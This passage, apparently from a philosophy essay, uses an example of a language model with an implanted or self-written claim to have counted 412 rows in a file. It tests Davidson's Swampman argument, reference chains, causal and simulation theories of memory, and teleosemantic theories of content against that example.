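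A more damaging objection comes from Davidson's own theory of interpretation. He often imagined a *radical interpreter*, who has to work out a speaker's language from scratch. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker accepts in which surroundings, and assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, whose objection Read and Allesøe report, point out that the interpreter doesn't need to know how the speaker learned the words. The method would therefore work on Swampman from the first day. Borgoni and Souza (2009), in *Davidson's Externalisms*, find the same conflict, since Davidson often wrote as if a creature has a mind whenever others can interpret it as having one. They also quote his later remark about Swampman and another of his examples: "I regret these sorties into science fiction". He thought the case for his view would be better without them.

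Lepore and Ludwig conclude that Davidson should give up the Swampman argument and keep the theory of interpretation. That theory on its own would support the functionalist verdict on implanted text, because an interpreter who studied how the model uses the figure 412 would reach the same interpretation no matter who wrote the sentence.

### Names and chains of use

People often talk about things they have never encountered, so many of their words must be connected to the world through other people. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, presents the best-known account of this connection, from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone names a thing, other people learn the name from the first users, and later speakers learn it from them. A speaker's use of the name refers to the thing at the start of this chain. Examining the person who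 says "John is in Paris" therefore isn't enough to find out which city "Paris" refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this account to language models. In their example, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly says that Peano, rather than Kurt Gödel, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, so that belief can't connect his word to Peano. His word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not refer to anyone.

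Mandelkern and Linzen dispute the common argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. They argue that these strings have histories that connect them to things, and that Luke didn't need access to the history of "Peano" to use the name to refer either. They think reference depends mainly on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name. They take its ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does, but they don't regard their argument as decisive.

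A sceptic might say that speakers also need the right intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whatever fits his beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that the speaker intend, perhaps without thinking about it, to use the word as the community does. Children meet this requirement, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

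Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the chain account covers only a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and words for natural kinds such as "water". They see no object at the start of the chain for "democracy" or "love". Words such as "here" and "I" depend on who is speaking and where, and they think a model has no suitable location and can't intend to communicate. They also reject the chain account more generally. In their view, words prompt a mind to form concepts, and people, rather than the words they use, refer to things.

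Their point about "I" matters for the sentence "I opened the file and counted 412 rows". If "I" refers to nothing there, the sentence makes no false claim about the model's past. But "I" may be able to refer without a speaker who has intentions. Users and developers take "I" in an assistant's turn to mean the assistant, and this convention could give the word its reference, much as it does in a recorded message that begins "I'm not at home".

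*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, published by the journal nonsite.org, makes another criticism in response to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who also argues that models inherit the reference of names from their training text. The essay argues that training uses this text only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as one might count the occurrences of "and" in books of philosophy. The counting doesn't depend on what the books say, so it doesn't pass on any reference. The essay still accepts that a model's statements can be true or false, because the model's designers intended it to produce true answers. A thermostat's display can truly state the temperature for the same reason.

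The evidence for this criticism is weak where it relies on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works. The comparison with counting also overlooks that what people wrote about Peano affects what a trained model writes about him, whereas a count of "and" does not depend on what the books are about. Still, Kripke's chains require more than causal influence, since each speaker normally intends to use the name as the previous one did. Koch thinks the model's design takes the place of this intention, and the essay denies it.

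### Two chains behind one sentence

A human developer wrote the sentence about 412 rows, so its words refer to things whether or not a model's own words do. The developer learned "row" from other English speakers and meant the file that the user had attached. Copying the sentence into the context doesn't change what its words refer to. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, makes this point with photocopies. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to the original page, even if nobody supervises the copier.

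When the user later asks about the file and the model answers "It has 412 rows", the model is using the words afresh. Its ability to use "row" comes from training text that people wrote, and the figure 412 comes from the developer. The self-written duplicate has no developer, so the words of the assistant's turn come only from the training text and the user's message about the file. The answer is still about the same thing in both conversations, because both causal histories lead back to rows and the user attached the same file.

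When a sentence contains a name, the two chains can lead to different things. Suppose a developer has a cat called Peano and inserts the sentence "I have checked Peano's records". The developer's "Peano" refers to the cat. In the duplicate transcript, which the model wrote itself, "Peano" comes from the training text, where the name nearly always refers to the mathematician. The tokens and the model's state are the same in both cases, but on the chain account the two sentences are about different things. So who wrote the words can affect what they refer to, just as the liquid a speaker grew up with affects what "water" refers to on Twin Earth.

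If the model then continues, "Peano's records are complete", it is less clear what the model refers to. It could be taking the name from the developer's sentence or from its training. A human listener in this position would normally intend to use the name as the developer did, even while wrongly thinking of a mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether anything in a model could play the role of this intention.

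If a name appears nowhere in the training text, the chain has to run through the conversation. Luke learned to refer to Peano from a single sentence, so on this account a model might learn a new name from a single implanted sentence. If the developer had invented both the name and the person it names, the chain would not lead to anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about whether the words a model produces refer to anything. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and say that the two questions can have different answers. The printed words "412 rows" could be about rows even if no state inside the model was.

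### Responding to the same object

In *Externalisms*, Davidson raises two problems for the idea that the normal cause of a perceptual belief fixes its content. First, seeing a cow involves a long series of causes, from the big bang through the cow to the stimulation of the viewer's nerves, and the theory has to explain why the belief is about the cow rather than another cause in the series. Second, it has to explain error, which the simple causal theory failed to do when Joan took a fox for a cat.

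His solution requires a second creature. Suppose two creatures can see both the cow and each other, and each has come to associate the other's reactions with cows. The cow is then the common cause of their reactions, since they don't share the light entering their eyes or the activity in their nerves. Sometimes one of them will react as if to a cow when the other doesn't, and each can notice the difference. Davidson thinks this makes it possible for them to have the idea of a mistake. He calls the arrangement *triangulation*, and considers it necessary for thought, though not sufficient. Reacting in the same way as others isn't enough, because all the sunflowers in a field turn towards the sun without having any concepts.

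Triangulation explains why Davidson objects to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The judge can't see what in the world causes the machine's answers, so the answers, however good, can't show that the machine means anything by them. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, concludes that language models don't overcome this objection.

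Mandelkern and Linzen give an example that separates their view from Davidson's. A man named Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. He communicates with others only through a screen that shows text and transmits his replies, which he gradually learns to use well. They expect most people to say that Izzy can refer to Peano, and the chain account implies that he can. But text is the only thing that Izzy and the people who write to him have both responded to. On Davidson's account, it is hard to see how Izzy could think about cows or mathematicians, because other people's direct experience of them does not supply the interaction he lacks.

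A model that handles only text is in a similar position. Under Davidson's theory, it would probably have no beliefs about files, and for the same reason whether the model or someone else wrote the turn about 412 rows. He would therefore have no special objection to implanted text.

Assistants that can open files and look at images come closer to meeting his condition. Suppose the user opens the file, sees 398 rows and tells the model it is wrong. The model then opens the same file and corrects itself. Both have responded to the same file, and each has received the other's response. It is unclear whether this would satisfy Davidson, who described creatures with long experience of observing each other. A conversation also doesn't normally change a model's weights, so any lasting effect of such exchanges would have to come from training. If a model has acquired beliefs in this way, it could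 have beliefs about a file it hasn't opened, as people have beliefs about places they haven't visited.

### The causal theory of memory

Memory needs a connection to one particular event. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's paper "Remembering" (1966) is the source of the modern causal theory. As Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, present it, a person remembers a past event if and only if:

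1. the person now represents the event;
2. the person experienced the event when it happened;
3. the experience caused the present representation through a *memory trace*, an internal state that the experience left behind.

Michaelian and Robins explain the last condition with the example of Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If Roger then invents a story that happens to match the show exactly, he isn't remembering the show, because it played no part in producing the story. If he had described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane described it back to him afterwards, the show would have helped cause what he now thinks, but he would have relearned about it without remembering it. He could still be remembering if a hint from Lane revived a trace he had kept. The trace must also supply the content of what he recalls, so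 he wouldn't be remembering if the show had only left him easy to hypnotize and Lane had then told him what happened there.

A person can remember something without knowing that they are remembering it. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary scene and produces an accurate picture of a place he saw as a child. He thinks he made the scene up, but on their theory he is remembering it.

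The inserted claim to have counted the rows and the self-written false claim both fail the second condition, because neither records a count. If the condition requires conscious experience, models may be unable to remember anything. The other cases are interesting only on a looser reading, where it is enough that the model took part in the event and registered it.

On the looser reading, who wrote the sentence does matter to a different memory, the memory of writing it. In the self-written duplicate, the model did write that it had counted 412 rows, so it might remember writing this. If the sentence was implanted, the model could only seem to remember writing it. The two states can be internally identical, since the causal theory separates remembering from relearning by how a state arose.

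Even a model that wrote the sentence may not remember doing so. When the customer's software sends the conversation back with each request, the information leaves the model and returns from outside, as Roger's did when he told Lane about the show. This looks like relearning, unless the stored transcript counts as part of the thing that remembers. If the service keeps the key-value cache from when the model wrote the sentence, that cache is a better candidate for a memory trace. It is still a further question whether anything in the cache represents the act of writing as well as the words. Experiments about stored plans have some bearing on this.

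The same issue arises if the model opened the file, miscounted its 398 rows as 412 and reported the result before the software deleted the record. If its own report can serve as a trace, the model may remember getting 412. That memory would be accurate, because the count did produce 412, but the model's belief about the file would be false. If the report can't serve as a trace, the model has only relearned what it did. In Sven Bernecker's later version of the theory, a memory can lose detail but not gain any. If the model added that it had left out the header row, and nothing in the record showed this, that part wouldn't be a memory.

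Implanting a true sentence can fail too. Suppose the model did count 412 rows, but the software erased every trace of the count, including the model's report. A developer who knows nothing about the count then happens to insert the sentence "I opened the file and counted 412 rows." The sentence is true of the model's past, but the model's state is like Roger's lucky story. If the developer had instead copied the sentence from a log of the original count, the case would be like Roger's conversation with Lane. The copied sentence would have reached the model in much the same way as its genuine turns do when the customer's software sends them back, so a causal theorist would need a reason to treat the two differently.

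### Quasi-memory and simulation

Sydney Shoemaker introduced *quasi-memory* in "Persons and Their Pasts" (1970). Quasi-memory is like memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. That experience must still cause the present state in the way that experiences cause ordinary memories. Some philosophers use memory to explain what makes someone the same person over time, and quasi-memory addresses the objection that this is circular because people can remember only their own experiences. Derek Parfit later gave the example of Jane, who receives copies of the traces that a visit to Venice left in Paul's brain. She seems to remember Venice from the inside, though she has never been there.

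The implanted claim about the rows isn't a quasi-memory, because nobody counted 412 rows. The self-written false claim isn't one either. Swampman's apparent memories of Davidson's house aren't quasi-memories, because they match Davidson's experiences only by coincidence.

A better candidate for quasi-memory is a conversation that software passes from one model to another. Suppose the first model opened a file and counted its rows, and the second finds the report of this among what look like its own turns. The second model didn't count the rows, but the first did, and that count helped produce the second model's state. Someone could object that this state came from a written report, and that reading someone's diary doesn't give the reader quasi-memories. But a model's own earlier actions often reach it through written reports too. If such a report can give the first model a memory, it should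 be able to give the second a quasi-memory. The second model would still be wrong to say that it had counted the rows itself.

Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory, set out in *Mental Time Travel* (2016), removes the causal condition. Memory research increasingly treats remembering as constructing a scene, much as imagining does, instead of retrieving a stored copy. Michaelian therefore takes remembering to be a kind of imagining. A person remembers an event if a properly functioning system for representing events from that person's past produces the representation, even if the event left no trace. Roger's lucky story still isn't a memory, but only because the accident left him with an unreliable system. If his system were working properly, what he learned from Lane could become part of a genuine memory.

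Without the causal condition, the inserted claim still isn't a successful memory, since the count never happened, but it fails in a different way. Michaelian distinguishes *misremembering*, in which a reliable system gets something wrong, from *confabulation*, in which the system is unreliable. Suppose a model has a system of the required kind, and that this system usually gets the past right when it relies on the assistant's earlier turns. A model that accepted the implanted sentence would then be misremembering. In the self-written case, the model first reported something it had never done, which looks like confabulation. If it later relied on that report, it would be misremembering, as it would with the implanted sentence.

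The lucky implantation could count as remembering on this theory, because the event belongs to the model's past and a reliable system represents it correctly. It would not count on the causal theory. Both conclusions depend on the transcript being part of a system meant to represent the model's past, which is doubtful when the transcript is mainly used to help the model write a suitable reply.

### Belief without memory

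People can have false beliefs about their own past without any corresponding memory. A woman might believe all her life that she met a famous singer when she was four, because her parents told her so. If they made the story up, she can't remember the meeting, but her belief is still about herself and the singer, and it is false because the two never met. The model could likewise believe that it had counted the rows. It fails Martin and Deutscher's second condition but could still meet the first, which requires only a representation of the event.

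The painter has the opposite combination, since he remembers the scene but doesn't believe that he ever saw it. Some philosophers would say that this isn't memory. Dorothea Debus, for example, thinks that a genuine memory must be relevant to what the person concludes about the past, usually by leading to a belief that the event happened. Stanley Klein argues that a memory must also come with a sense of having been there. He concludes that a patient known as RB lacked genuine memory, because RB could retrieve information from his past experiences but didn't feel that the resulting memories were his. These extra requirements narrow what counts as memory without making it any harder to have a false belief about the past.

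The woman's belief has content because she already knew what meeting someone was, and she could know this without having met the singer. Likewise, a model might be able to represent counting without having counted these rows. The causal theory of memory explains why the model wouldn't remember the count, but assumes it can represent one. For Davidson, that ability would itself require a past in which the model had dealt with countable things and with others who responded to them.

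## The teleosemantic case that selection history fixes content

Davidson traced thought to a creature's own dealings with the world and with other creatures. Another group of historical theories, called *teleosemantics*, starts from biology. On these theories, a state's content depends on the functions of the mechanisms that make or use it. Most versions explain these functions by ancestry. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that fails to pump blood can still have this function, and teleosemantics explains false beliefs in a similar way.

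### The disjunction problem

The simple causal theory could not explain how Joan was mistaken about the fox. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because each apparent mistake adds an "or" to the content. A natural repair is to count only the causes that operate in good situations. Perhaps Joan's state means *cat* because only cats would cause it in daylight and at close range, and she saw the fox at dusk. But this repair requires an account of what makes a situation good. It would be circular to answer that good situations are those in which Joan gets things right, since the theory has to explain what getting things right is.

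Many philosophers appeal to "normal conditions". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that nobody can define these without looking at the past. Her example is Amos, a mouse disposed to run from cats. Normal conditions for Amos can't be average conditions in the universe, because the average place is almost empty and close to absolute zero. They can't be average conditions for mice either. If someone threw every other mouse into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of space, and Amos's main disposition under them would be to explode. Nor can they be the conditions in which he would do best, because those include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which mice lived when their dispositions actually helped them survive.

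### Functions and failure

A can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan asks what puts these in the same category as working ones. Resemblance is not enough, because driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and scratches that a glacier left on a rock are not a word even if they look like "green".

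A thing's present effects don't settle the matter either. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. By this definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces no rain hasn't malfunctioned, because clouds have no purpose. Lewis allowed for failure by appealing to what is typical in a population, but some functions typically go unperformed. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, mentions the reflex that makes people blink when something comes near an eye. It may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps dirt out, but the few useful blinks explain why people have it.

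Millikan bases her notion of a *proper function* on such useful occasions. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, the copied features helped them do F, and it exists partly because they did F. Millikan adds in *Biofunctions* (2021) that these features must also have been selected over alternatives. By "proper" she means a thing's own, as in "property", not that performing the function is good. She offers the definition as a technical tool and does not claim that it captures the ordinary meaning of "function".

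A thing can therefore have a proper function that it fails to perform because it is too damaged or because its surroundings prevent it, and misrepresentation is a failure of this kind.

### Producers, consumers and mapping rules

Millikan's theory of content involves two cooperating mechanisms, a *producer* that makes a representation and a *consumer* that responds to it. They can be parts of one animal or two different animals. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover when they hear the splash. Here the first beaver is the producer and the others are consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the splash gets its content, in steps that come to this:

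1. Identify what the consumers' response is for. Diving has the function of getting beavers out of danger, because that is how it helped their ancestors.
2. Look at the past occasions on which diving helped, and ask what had to be true for it to help. There had to be danger near the splash at the time. Otherwise the beavers merely wasted energy.
3. State this correspondence as a rule that covers every splash.

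Millikan calls the result a *mapping rule*:

splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*

The rule determines the content of each splash. If a beaver slaps the water because a falling branch startled it, the splash still means, falsely, that there is danger.

The correspondence between splashes and danger is what Millikan calls a *Normal condition*, a circumstance that helps explain how a mechanism performed its function on the occasions that caused it to persist. A Normal condition need not be common. Even if most splashes were false alarms, danger would still explain why diving at the sound had been worthwhile.

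Her other main example is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of one part of the dance, the waggle run, guide the flight of the other bees. The mapping rule has more variables than the beaver's:

run with direction *α* and length *s*, at place *l* and time *t* → nectar in direction *r*(*α*), at distance *d*(*s*) from *l*, at time *t*

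Changing a bee's waggle run changes the location it represents in a regular way. The rule relating the two therefore gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

Bees sometimes find nectar by following a false dance. They may come across nectar on the way to the spot the dance indicates, a strong east wind may blow them to a patch further west, or someone may trap them at the spot and take them to a good site. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Millikan (2021) argues that none of this affects what the dance means. She writes that a representation's truth condition "has nothing whatever to do with the particular case". The content comes from a single explanation that covers most past successes, so it would make no difference if a few ancestral bees had been lucky in the same way.

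Successful flights also depended on clean air and a route free of bee-eaters. But the dance doesn't mean that the air is clean, because bees can't vary their dances with air quality. For a state to have content, Millikan requires its producer to have had, at least in some past circumstances, a systematic way of making its representations correspond to the relevant condition, and its consumer to have relied on that correspondence.

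The theory treats beliefs similarly. Suppose someone wants to stay dry and believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help satisfy this desire in the way beliefs are designed to only if the umbrella is there. On a parallel account, a model's state would mean that the file has 412 rows if dividing a total by 412 gives the right average only when the file has 412 rows. But this account would require the model's mechanisms to have proper functions, and it is disputed whether training can supply them.

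### Food, or something small and dark

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. On Millikan's theory, the consumer of the frog's visual state is its prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to feed the frog. The mechanism could do so only when food was present, so the visual state means that there is food there. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, the state is false. Similarly, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines the call's truth condition.

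The American philosopher Fred Dretske started instead from the information that a state carries. On his strict definition, a state R *indicates* a condition C only if C actually holds and, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A state can't indicate something false, but it can fail to perform its function of indicating something. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

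He found a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside them align with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to oxygen-free mud. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygenated water, where they die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the nearby magnetic field. Natural selection favoured the magnets for doing both, since they indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the field's direction.

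In 1986 Dretske responded that only creatures that learn can have states with definite contents. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, no fixed list of nearby signs covers everything its state responds to, so the state must represent the thing itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this seems to rule out errors by innate senses. Dretske appears to have later dropped the general requirement, though he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

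Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, paid more attention to the sensory system that produces a state, and asked what natural selection had favoured that system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never been able to detect nutritional value, so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. In her view, the state means that something small, dark and moving is present, and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has seen it correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

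Neander also had to explain why the state isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye, since the visual system responds to that too. She answered that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the object is the content.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski devised an imaginary case on which Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this benefit. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them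 to reach a red flag. Neander's theory has the more natural result that the state represents red. But she offered it only for perception, and a causal account would be hard to extend to all thoughts, because some are about things that cannot have caused them, such as tomorrow.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows more kinds of history to supply content. Shea looks for systems that produce an outcome *robustly*, that is, in response to different inputs and in varying circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light qualifies to a minimal degree, but one that responds only to temperature doesn't. The system's internal components must also relate usefully to the world, such as by carrying information about it or mirroring its structure.

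Finally, some process must have *stabilized* the outcome. Natural selection is one such process, but an individual can also learn from feedback to repeat what worked, and a system can persist because the outcome has helped it survive. Shea allows deliberate design to take the place of stabilization. His theory doesn't require an evolutionary past, since a system could acquire the necessary history within its own lifetime. Among other teleosemanticists, Millikan has long accepted that selection among copied cultural items can create functions, and Dretske gave learning a similar role.

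### How new states inherit functions

The philosopher Justin Garson argues that teleosemantics has trouble with thoughts about anything evolutionarily new, such as microwave ovens, because natural selection never favoured anyone for having such thoughts. The number of rows in a data file would be another example. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that Millikan solved the problem in 1984 with three connected definitions.

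A *relational* proper function is the function of producing something that bears a certain relation to something else. Millikan's example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. It has no function of producing any particular colour. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. (Biologists think the colour changes may also serve as social signals, but the example needs only the matching.)

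An *adapted* proper function is what the relational function requires in particular circumstances. When the chameleon is on a brown branch, the mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown. The branch is the *adaptor*, the thing to which the product must bear the relation. If the chameleon moves to a green leaf, the leaf becomes the adaptor and the mechanism no longer has that function.

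A *derived* proper function belongs to the product. The brown colour has the function of hiding the chameleon, which it inherits from the mechanism that made it. A product inherits only those functions that come later in the same chain of effects. As Roloff sets out the definition, a product has a derived function F₂ if and only if:

1. the mechanism that made it has two functions, F₁ and F₂;
2. the mechanism performs F₂ by first performing F₁, so that F₂ lies further along the chain;
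3. the mechanism made the product in a way that at least approximates the Normal way of performing F₁.

In the chameleon's case, F₁ is making the skin match the branch and F₂ is hiding the animal. The same pattern fits learning and thought:

| Mechanism | Relational function | Adaptor | Product | Derived function of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's pigment mechanism | Make the skin match its background | A brown branch | Brown skin | Hide the chameleon |
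| Honeybee's dance mechanism | Make a dance that corresponds to the location of nectar | Nectar to the southeast | A particular dance | Send other bees southeast |
| Young sea otter's learning mechanism | Make the otter eat what its mother eats | A mother that eats sea urchins | An inner state | Make the otter collect and eat sea urchins |
| Human concept-forming mechanism | Form a concept of what the person has come across | Democracy | A concept of democracy | Collect and store information about democracies |

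A sea otter whose mother eats abalone will acquire a state with a different function, although the same mechanism made it. Millikan treats this seemingly new function as the old relational function at work in a new setting. One mechanism can also produce another with its own relational functions. For example, the mechanisms that form concepts contribute to those that form beliefs. In this way, even a person's unique belief that persimmons cure mumps can have a proper function.

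The table's last row is more speculative than the others. Roloff says only that people plausibly have such flexible mechanisms, and Millikan acknowledges that little is known about the general principles of how concepts develop. The definitions show how a thought about democracy could have content even if none of the thinker's ancestors thought about democracy, but whether human brains work this way is a question for psychology.

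Garson objects that derived functions are an artificial addition to the theory. Garson and David Papineau, a founder of teleosemantics, propose that things can acquire functions directly by persisting because of their effects, as some connections between brain cells do while others disappear. Roloff answers that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones. If a mechanism has the function of matching skin to background, and the background is brown, then it has the function of turning the skin brown without any addition to the theory. This defends Millikan's definitions well, but Roloff accepts that it is no argument against the kind of function Garson and Papineau propose.

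### When production goes wrong

Garson and Papineau also test the third condition with the example of addictive drugs. A reward normally makes the brain release dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the rewarded behaviour. Alcohol and nicotine make the brain release dopamine without such a reward, and so strengthen the connections that led the person to take them. Garson and Papineau argue that these connections have no derived functions, because the normal learning process did not produce them.

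Roloff thinks they do. The dopamine strengthened the connections in the usual way, and only its source was unusual, so the whole process still approximates the Normal one. Millikan's theory has to allow for approximation, because if belief-forming mechanisms had to work in a completely Normal way to give a belief its function, every belief would be true. But Millikan doesn't say how close the approximation must be, which is an obvious weakness. A mistaken belief can clearly have a function, but it is much less clear whether a belief has one when an outsider has interfered with the mechanism that formed it.

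People who use things can also give them functions. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver, which can inherit a function from someone's intention to drive one particular screw into one particular piece of wood.

A mechanism that has no function cannot pass one on to its products. If a mutation produces an entirely new mechanism, the mechanism's first products have no functions, however useful they are. Swampman's whole body lacks functions for the same reason.

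### Millikan's two missing histories

Millikan says that an accidental double's heart does not have the function of circulating blood, and its eyes do not have the function of helping it find its way. Scratching an itch has no function for it either. Since its parts have no functions, they cannot malfunction, and none of its states can be mistaken. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan remarks that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She infers that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think at all, a conclusion many people find absurd.

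The evolutionary history and the individual history that Swampman lacks do different work in her argument.

Evolutionary history determines which science applies to Swampman. In *Explanation in Biopsychology* (2021), Millikan explores the view that the categories of psychology, such as belief and desire, are categories of function, defined by evolutionary history rather than present dispositions. In *On Swampkinds* she uses salivation to show why human psychology doesn't extend to Swampman. We can infer from humans generally salivating that Davidson probably does, and from Davidson salivating that Swampman probably does too, but these inferences rest on different facts. Humans resemble one another because they have copied their genes from a common stock and faced similar pressures, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules are arranged the same way. Nothing explains a resemblance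 between Swampman and humans in general, since lightning could as easily have produced a starfish or a copy of the Eiffel Tower.

Millikan's reply answers only part of the functionalist argument. She shows that nobody could have predicted Swampman's reactions from facts about humans alone, but functionalists can still ask what, if not beliefs, explains why predictions based on Davidson's psychology succeed.

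An individual's history determines what their thoughts refer to. Functionalists who favour long roles hope to connect Swampman's thoughts with things in the world through his present dispositions. Millikan argues that such dispositions don't pick out any particular things. Swampman's actual behaviour can't determine what he is thinking about either, because he will make mistakes. He may mistake his wife's sister Elise for his wife in the garden and never find out. He may also have a thought about molybdenum and never come across the metal or use what he knows of it.

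The functionalist must therefore count what Swampman *would* do in other situations, and Millikan asks which ones. In some, his wife wears a perfect disguise. In others, people in Australia who look just like Davidson's friends have moved to Berkeley. The functionalist must also decide whether he may use glasses or a telescope, and whether his reactions to mechanical rabbits at Disneyland count. Different answers would give his thoughts different objects, and Millikan sees no principled way to choose among them without looking at the past. She admits that she is shifting the burden of proof, so her argument challenges functionalists but doesn't prove that they can't respond.

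An ordinary person's past limits what her thoughts can be about. Millikan's experience has trained her to tell beeches from elms in reasonable light, but not to tell elms from ash trees as easily. Her evolutionary past determines how such experience fixes what her thoughts are about. In the simpler case of the sea otter, evolution made the mother's diet what matters, and the individual otter's experience determined that this diet was sea urchins.

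One of Millikan's opening examples is a person with a normal evolutionary past whose neural connections all came from severe electric shocks. The person's brain might be wired just like that of someone who had lived an ordinary life. She first asks whether this person's thoughts would refer to anything, or whether that would be just a choice of words. Her later argument implies that they would not, because the person's ideas lack the necessary history of contact. Unlike Swampman, this person would at least have a brain with the function of forming concepts and beliefs, so it would make sense to say that something had gone wrong.

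### A type's history and a single state's cause

The shocked brain shows that evolutionary history alone isn't enough for reference on Millikan's view, but not that each thought needs a normal cause of its own. Every connection in the shocked brain has the wrong origin, so it has no properly formed concepts for a new thought to use. Someone with ordinary concepts who misreads a label or believes a lie does have properly formed concepts to use.

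Millikan, Dretske, Neander and Shea all explain content mainly by the history of a mechanism or a type of state, and much less by what triggered one instance of it. If an optical illusion makes a person's visual system produce its state for red when nothing red is there, Neander says the state still represents red and is false. If a branch startles a beaver into splashing, the splash still means danger. In both cases the unusual cause makes the representation false but doesn't change its content.

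Suppose a bee finds nectar to the southeast but makes an error in its dance, so that the waggle run corresponds to the southwest. The mechanism that produced the dance had the adapted function of sending the other bees southeast, where the nectar is. But Millikan also says that all dances of the species share the function of making bees fly in a direction that corresponds to the dance's own form. Under the mapping rule, this dance means that there is nectar to the southwest, even though the nectar's actual location helped cause the dance.

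Millikan treats sentences similarly. Speakers keep using the forms of a language because hearers respond often enough in ways that benefit both. Statements have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, since people would stop believing statements if too many were false. A lie has this public function even though the liar intends the opposite. By this standard, the developer's sentence about 412 rows has the function of giving its readers a true belief about the file, whatever the developer intended.

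A single state's origin still matters in some ways. It helps determine whether the state belongs to the relevant type, and the glacier's scratches do not belong to it. The mechanism must also have produced the state in something close to the Normal way, and any concepts involved need a suitable past in the individual's own life. For the 412 rows, a teleosemantic theorist would first ask what functions the model's text-handling mechanisms have, and then whether a developer's sentence interferes with how they work. If the mechanisms have the right functions and process the sentence in the ordinary way, the resulting state has the same content as if the model had written the sentence itself.

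## Replies to the Swampman objection

Teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no thoughts, and many philosophers take this as a refutation. Their argument applies equally to any other theory on which a creature with no past can have no content:

1. If Swampman came into existence, he would have thoughts.
2. If a historical theory of content is true, Swampman would have no thoughts if he came into existence.
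3. So no historical theory of content is true.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep a historical theory has to reject a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides can agree that Swampman would have narrow content, as long as narrow content need not be content in the full sense. They disagree about whether his states would be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, in the ordinary sense.

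In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau recalls that a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat people like Swampman if they have no thoughts. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious, which would be reason enough not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that cows are presumably conscious too, yet most people accept killing them painlessly because cows don't make plans or pursue projects. Without beliefs and desires, Swampman couldn't do these things either.

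Swampman's whole mind lacks a history, but a mind with a normal history can also contain a single state with an abnormal cause. Suppose lightning strikes near an ordinary woman called Ann and rearranges a few connections in her brain, leaving her exactly as she would have been if she had seen her bicycle in the cellar. The bicycle is in the shed, but Ann goes to the cellar to fetch it. Philosophers who reply differently to the Swampman objection should also disagree about Ann.

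### Belief and water

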